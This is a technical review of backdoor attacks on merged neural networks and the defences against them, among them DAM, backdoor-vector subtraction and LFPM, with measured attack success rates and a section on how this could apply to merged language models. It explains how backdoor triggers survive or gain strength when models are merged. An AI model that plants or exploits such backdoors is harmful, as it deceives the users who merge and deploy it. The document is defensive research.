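RESISC45 is a clear case of succession, because the ASR was high only when the RESISC45 model had a backdoor. EuroSAT is a weaker case than it looks, because its ASR was 85.63% even with a clean EuroSAT model, so most of the effect doesn't depend on that model's backdoor.

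The SVHN model was clean in both merges, but the ASR on its task still rose from 36.24% to 73.15% in one and 89.36% in the other. Yang and colleagues attribute this to transfer. Transfer is probably part of the explanation, because the rise was larger when one of the backdoored models was the MNIST model, which also recognises digits. But the BadMerging experiments showed that, even without any backdoor, a trigger tuned to the network can work better after a merge because the merged model is closer to the base model. Merging six clean models would separate the two effects, but Yang and colleagues use individual clean models as their baseline.

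TrojViT also computes its trigger to suit the network. In most of these tests the trigger covered 2,304 pixels, nearly five times the area of BadMerging's default patch. Both facts may help explain why TrojViT survived simple averaging when BadNets mostly lost its effect.

### Merging only the safer weight changes

Defense-Aware Merging (DAM), a defence by Yang and colleagues, learns a mask that determines how much of each weight change to keep. Where the mask removes a change completely, the weight returns to its value in the base model. The user needs unlabelled pictures for every task but doesn't need to know the trigger or which models are malicious.

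DAM alternates between three adjustments. It tunes the merging coefficients so that the merged model makes confident predictions on ordinary pictures. It then searches, for each task, for a pattern that imitates the effect of an unknown trigger when added to the pictures. Finally, it updates the mask to reduce the total loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{altered}},$$

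where the first term comes from the ordinary pictures and the second from the pictures with the added pattern. A larger $\alpha$ favours safety over accuracy.

The method assumes that the base model is safe. That assumption is reasonable for an injected trigger like the one in BadNets, but BadMerging's trigger exploits a weakness that could remain when the method returns weights to their original values.

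With two backdoored models in the merge, DAM had an average ASR of 35.77% over the six tasks and an accuracy of 85.23%, compared with 37.66% and 85.93% for the most accurate ordinary merge. With four backdoored models, DAM reduced the ASR by more, from 44.51% to 33.95% on the four affected tasks, and average accuracy again fell by less than one point. The merged model was still unsafe in both cases, with an ASR above 82% on EuroSAT.

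Yang and colleagues also tested a simpler precaution, adding a second, clean model for each of the two backdoored tasks. With these extra models, plain averaging gave an average ASR of 29.51%, lower than DAM had reached without them, though accuracy was also slightly lower, at 83.81%. DAM with the extra models had an ASR of 24.52%, about the same as that of the separate clean models. But a user wouldn't know which tasks need a second model, or whether that model is clean.

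Yang and colleagues also conclude that DAM defends successfully against BadMerging, because adding the attack raised the average ASR only from 35.77% to 36.35%. Their comparison doesn't include the same attack without DAM, so it doesn't show how much of the attack DAM stopped. An average over six tasks could also hide a large increase on one of them.

### Subtracting a backdoor vector

Pawlak and colleagues propose Injection BV Subtraction (IBVS), a defence that needs no information about the attack. The user trains a backdoor with a simple trigger, such as a white square, computes its backdoor vector (BV) and subtracts that vector from the merged model.

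Subtracting a known backdoor's vector can only work against an unknown attack if different backdoors change the weights in similar ways. There is some evidence that they do, since adding a BadNets vector strengthened a BadMerging attack in experiments, so subtracting one should weaken it.

Zhu and colleagues re-tested subtraction alongside their own defence, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM). They merged six ViT-B/32 models, each for a different task, and used a make of car as the target class. The table shows the percentage ASR on cars and the average percentage clean accuracy over the six tasks.

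| Defence | BadMerging, ASR | BadMerging, accuracy | LoBAM, ASR | LoBAM, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.42 | 63.62 | 86.12 | 58.36 |
| Subtraction | 64.18 | 42.85 | 8.56 | 38.77 |
| LFPM | 0.49 | 58.67 | 3.84 | 54.45 |

Subtraction removed most of LoBAM's backdoor but only about a third of BadMerging's. In both cases, clean accuracy fell by about 20 points, and accuracy on traffic signs fell below 17%. On the larger ViT-L/14, BadMerging's attack success rate rose from 85.01% to 90.26% after subtraction. Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the difficulty of separating the weights that serve the backdoor from those that serve ordinary tasks.

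The re-test may be somewhat unfair to the method. Pawlak and colleagues worked mainly with merges of models for the same task, where the method could perform better. Zhu and colleagues subtracted twice the backdoor vector, which they found to be the best compromise, but they were comparing the method with a defence of their own.

### Adding an anti-backdoor model

LFPM adds one more model to the merge. The user trains an anti-backdoor model with weights $\theta_{\text{anti}}$ and mixes it with the merged model:

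$$\theta_{\text{defended}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{merged}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{anti}}$$

The training uses 10,000 labelled photos from ImageNet, a large general collection, and has two stages. In the first stage, LFPM looks for 16 directions in the merged model's image features that contribute little to correct classification. It then learns an addition to the input that changes the features mainly along those directions. This addition stands in for the unknown trigger, which also has to change the model's answer without changing what the picture shows.

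In the second stage, LFPM trains the anti-backdoor model to cancel the effect of the addition. For a picture $x'$ that includes it, the training mixes the features of the two models,

$$F = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{V}_{\text{merged}}(x') + \alpha\,\mathcal{V}_{\text{anti}}(x'),$$

and rewards the correct class. BadMerging's interpolation loss also mixes the features of two models, but it rewards the attacker's target class. LFPM therefore turns the attack's own method into a defence, and both rely on features changing almost in a straight line as the weights change.

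LFPM relies on near-linearity, but Zhu and colleagues found that after training this held only for $\alpha$ between about 0.6 and 1, and they used 0.5 against BadMerging. The measured results are still good, but the theory doesn't fully explain them.

The ASR also fell to about 1% in merges by simple averaging, TIES and DELLA, and to 0.89% on ViT-L/14. Against an attacker who knew the defence, it was 2.38%. With two malicious models in one merge, the ASR was 0.68% on cars and 9.84% on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes. A clean CIFAR-10 model chose the target class about as often, on 10.56% of triggered pictures, presumably because a tenth of them really show it.

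Most of the accuracy loss was on two tasks. In the merge with BadMerging, accuracy dropped from 62.16% to 45.66% on satellite images and from 43.05% to 33.28% on traffic signs, while no other task lost more than three points. A user who looked only at the average would miss this, because it fell by only five points. ImageNet consists mostly of everyday photos, so the training may have done little to preserve accuracy on these two tasks.

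Two simpler defences that train against small worst-case changes to the weights worked about as well as LFPM against LoBAM, with ASRs of 3.18% and 3.07%. Both used the artificial addition from LFPM's first stage, which may explain much of their success. Against BadMerging, LFPM had clearly better accuracy than either. LFPM took about 19 minutes to run, compared with almost four hours for subtraction, which requires training both a clean and a backdoored model.

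### What could carry over to language models

Subtracting a backdoor vector would need the least adaptation for text, since anyone can compute one for a language model. But results on CLIP are weak evidence of how much performance a language model would lose on clean inputs.

Like BadMerging, DAM and LFPM depend on some properties of image classifiers. Both search for a continuous change to the input and score the result against a list of classes. For text, a defender could alter the word embeddings instead. This seems plausible because Yang and colleagues borrow part of their reasoning from earlier work that used embeddings to remove safety backdoors from language models. The training would still have to cover a whole answer, token by token.

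BadMerging largely withstood the older defences its designers tested it against, so LFPM would be an advance if other groups can reproduce its results.

Choosing a different merging algorithm is unlikely to stop the strongest text attack. In *RogueMerge*, Zhang and colleagues tested their attack across more than 170 merged language models and six merging algorithms, and it consistently outperformed other attacks. Giving the clean models more weight helped only a little.

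### Checks before and after a merge

Researchers can measure a backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) because they know the trigger. A user doesn't know the trigger, and ordinary prompts won't activate a well-made backdoor, so the following checks can give reason to suspect a model but can't prove that it is clean.

| Check | What it might reveal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | A model whose origin nobody can account for | Inference from the threat model |
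| Contributed model on its advertised task | Damage from strong amplification | Tested; exposes LoBAM on Llama but misses Merge Hijacking |
| Merges at several coefficients | Side effects that grow with the coefficient | Inference from the merging formula |
| Merges with and without each model | Which model causes a strange output | Inference from the merging formula |
| Paraphrased prompts | Answers that depend on one odd word | Tested as a defence, not as a way to find backdoors |

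The usual attack starts when somebody chooses to merge a model the attacker uploaded, so provenance matters. The safest choices are models from the user's own team or from a known developer who publishes the training data and code. A high benchmark score doesn't show that a model is safe, as RogueMerge's malicious model followed instructions slightly better than a clean one. Leaving out a doubtful download usually sacrifices little performance, given that Hitit and colleagues gained less than 1% on average from merging random public models. However, provenance alone isn't enough, because a trustworthy developer may have trained on data that somebody else poisoned.

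The MergeBackdoor attack, which Wang and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2025, showed that models that look clean separately can be harmful once merged. Users therefore need to test the merged model itself.

Testing at several coefficients could make a backdoor's side effects easier to see. In the toy example, a backdoor amplified by a factor of 2 did no visible harm to a clean picture at coefficients of 0.3 and 1. At a coefficient of 2, the picture's margin of $3 - 2c$ falls to −1, so the model misclassifies it. A user could raise one model's coefficient far above the planned value and see whether the merged model starts giving the same odd answer to unrelated prompts. Clean models also break down at high coefficients, so the user would need to test every contributed model this way and compare how they fail.

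The user should also repeat all tests after raising a coefficient, because a higher coefficient can push a backdoor past its threshold. Zhu and colleagues address a similar problem by mixing the merged model with an anti-backdoor model and averaging the attack success rate over all values of the mixing weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, but this again requires knowing the trigger.

To compare merges with and without each model, someone with $n$ contributed models needs $n + 1$ merges. The other coefficients should stay the same. In a plain average of four models, for example, removing one would normally raise the others' coefficients from 1/4 to 1/3, which would change the behaviour of the merge for an unrelated reason. With task arithmetic and fixed coefficients, the two merges differ by exactly the contribution of the missing model $j$:

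$$\theta_{\text{merged}} - \theta_{\text{without } j} = c_j\,\Delta_j$$

With TIES the difference is less tidy, because removing one model can change which direction the algorithm picks for a weight.

The user can then run the same prompts through both merges and look for answers that change on tasks unrelated to model $j$. The prompts should include rare words, symbols and unusual grammar, since the published text attacks use triggers like these. Searching for one-token triggers may even be practical. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and 20 prompts per token, a search would need about 1.3 million short answers per merge. The search quickly becomes impractical for longer triggers. The merge without the suspect model might also serve as CleanGen's reference model, since it has learned most of the same tasks, but this too is untested.

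The comparison can miss a trigger that exploits a weakness in the base model, as BadMerging's does, because both merges have that weakness. People who merge image classifiers should therefore also test the merged model with patches tuned on the base model, whose weights they already have.
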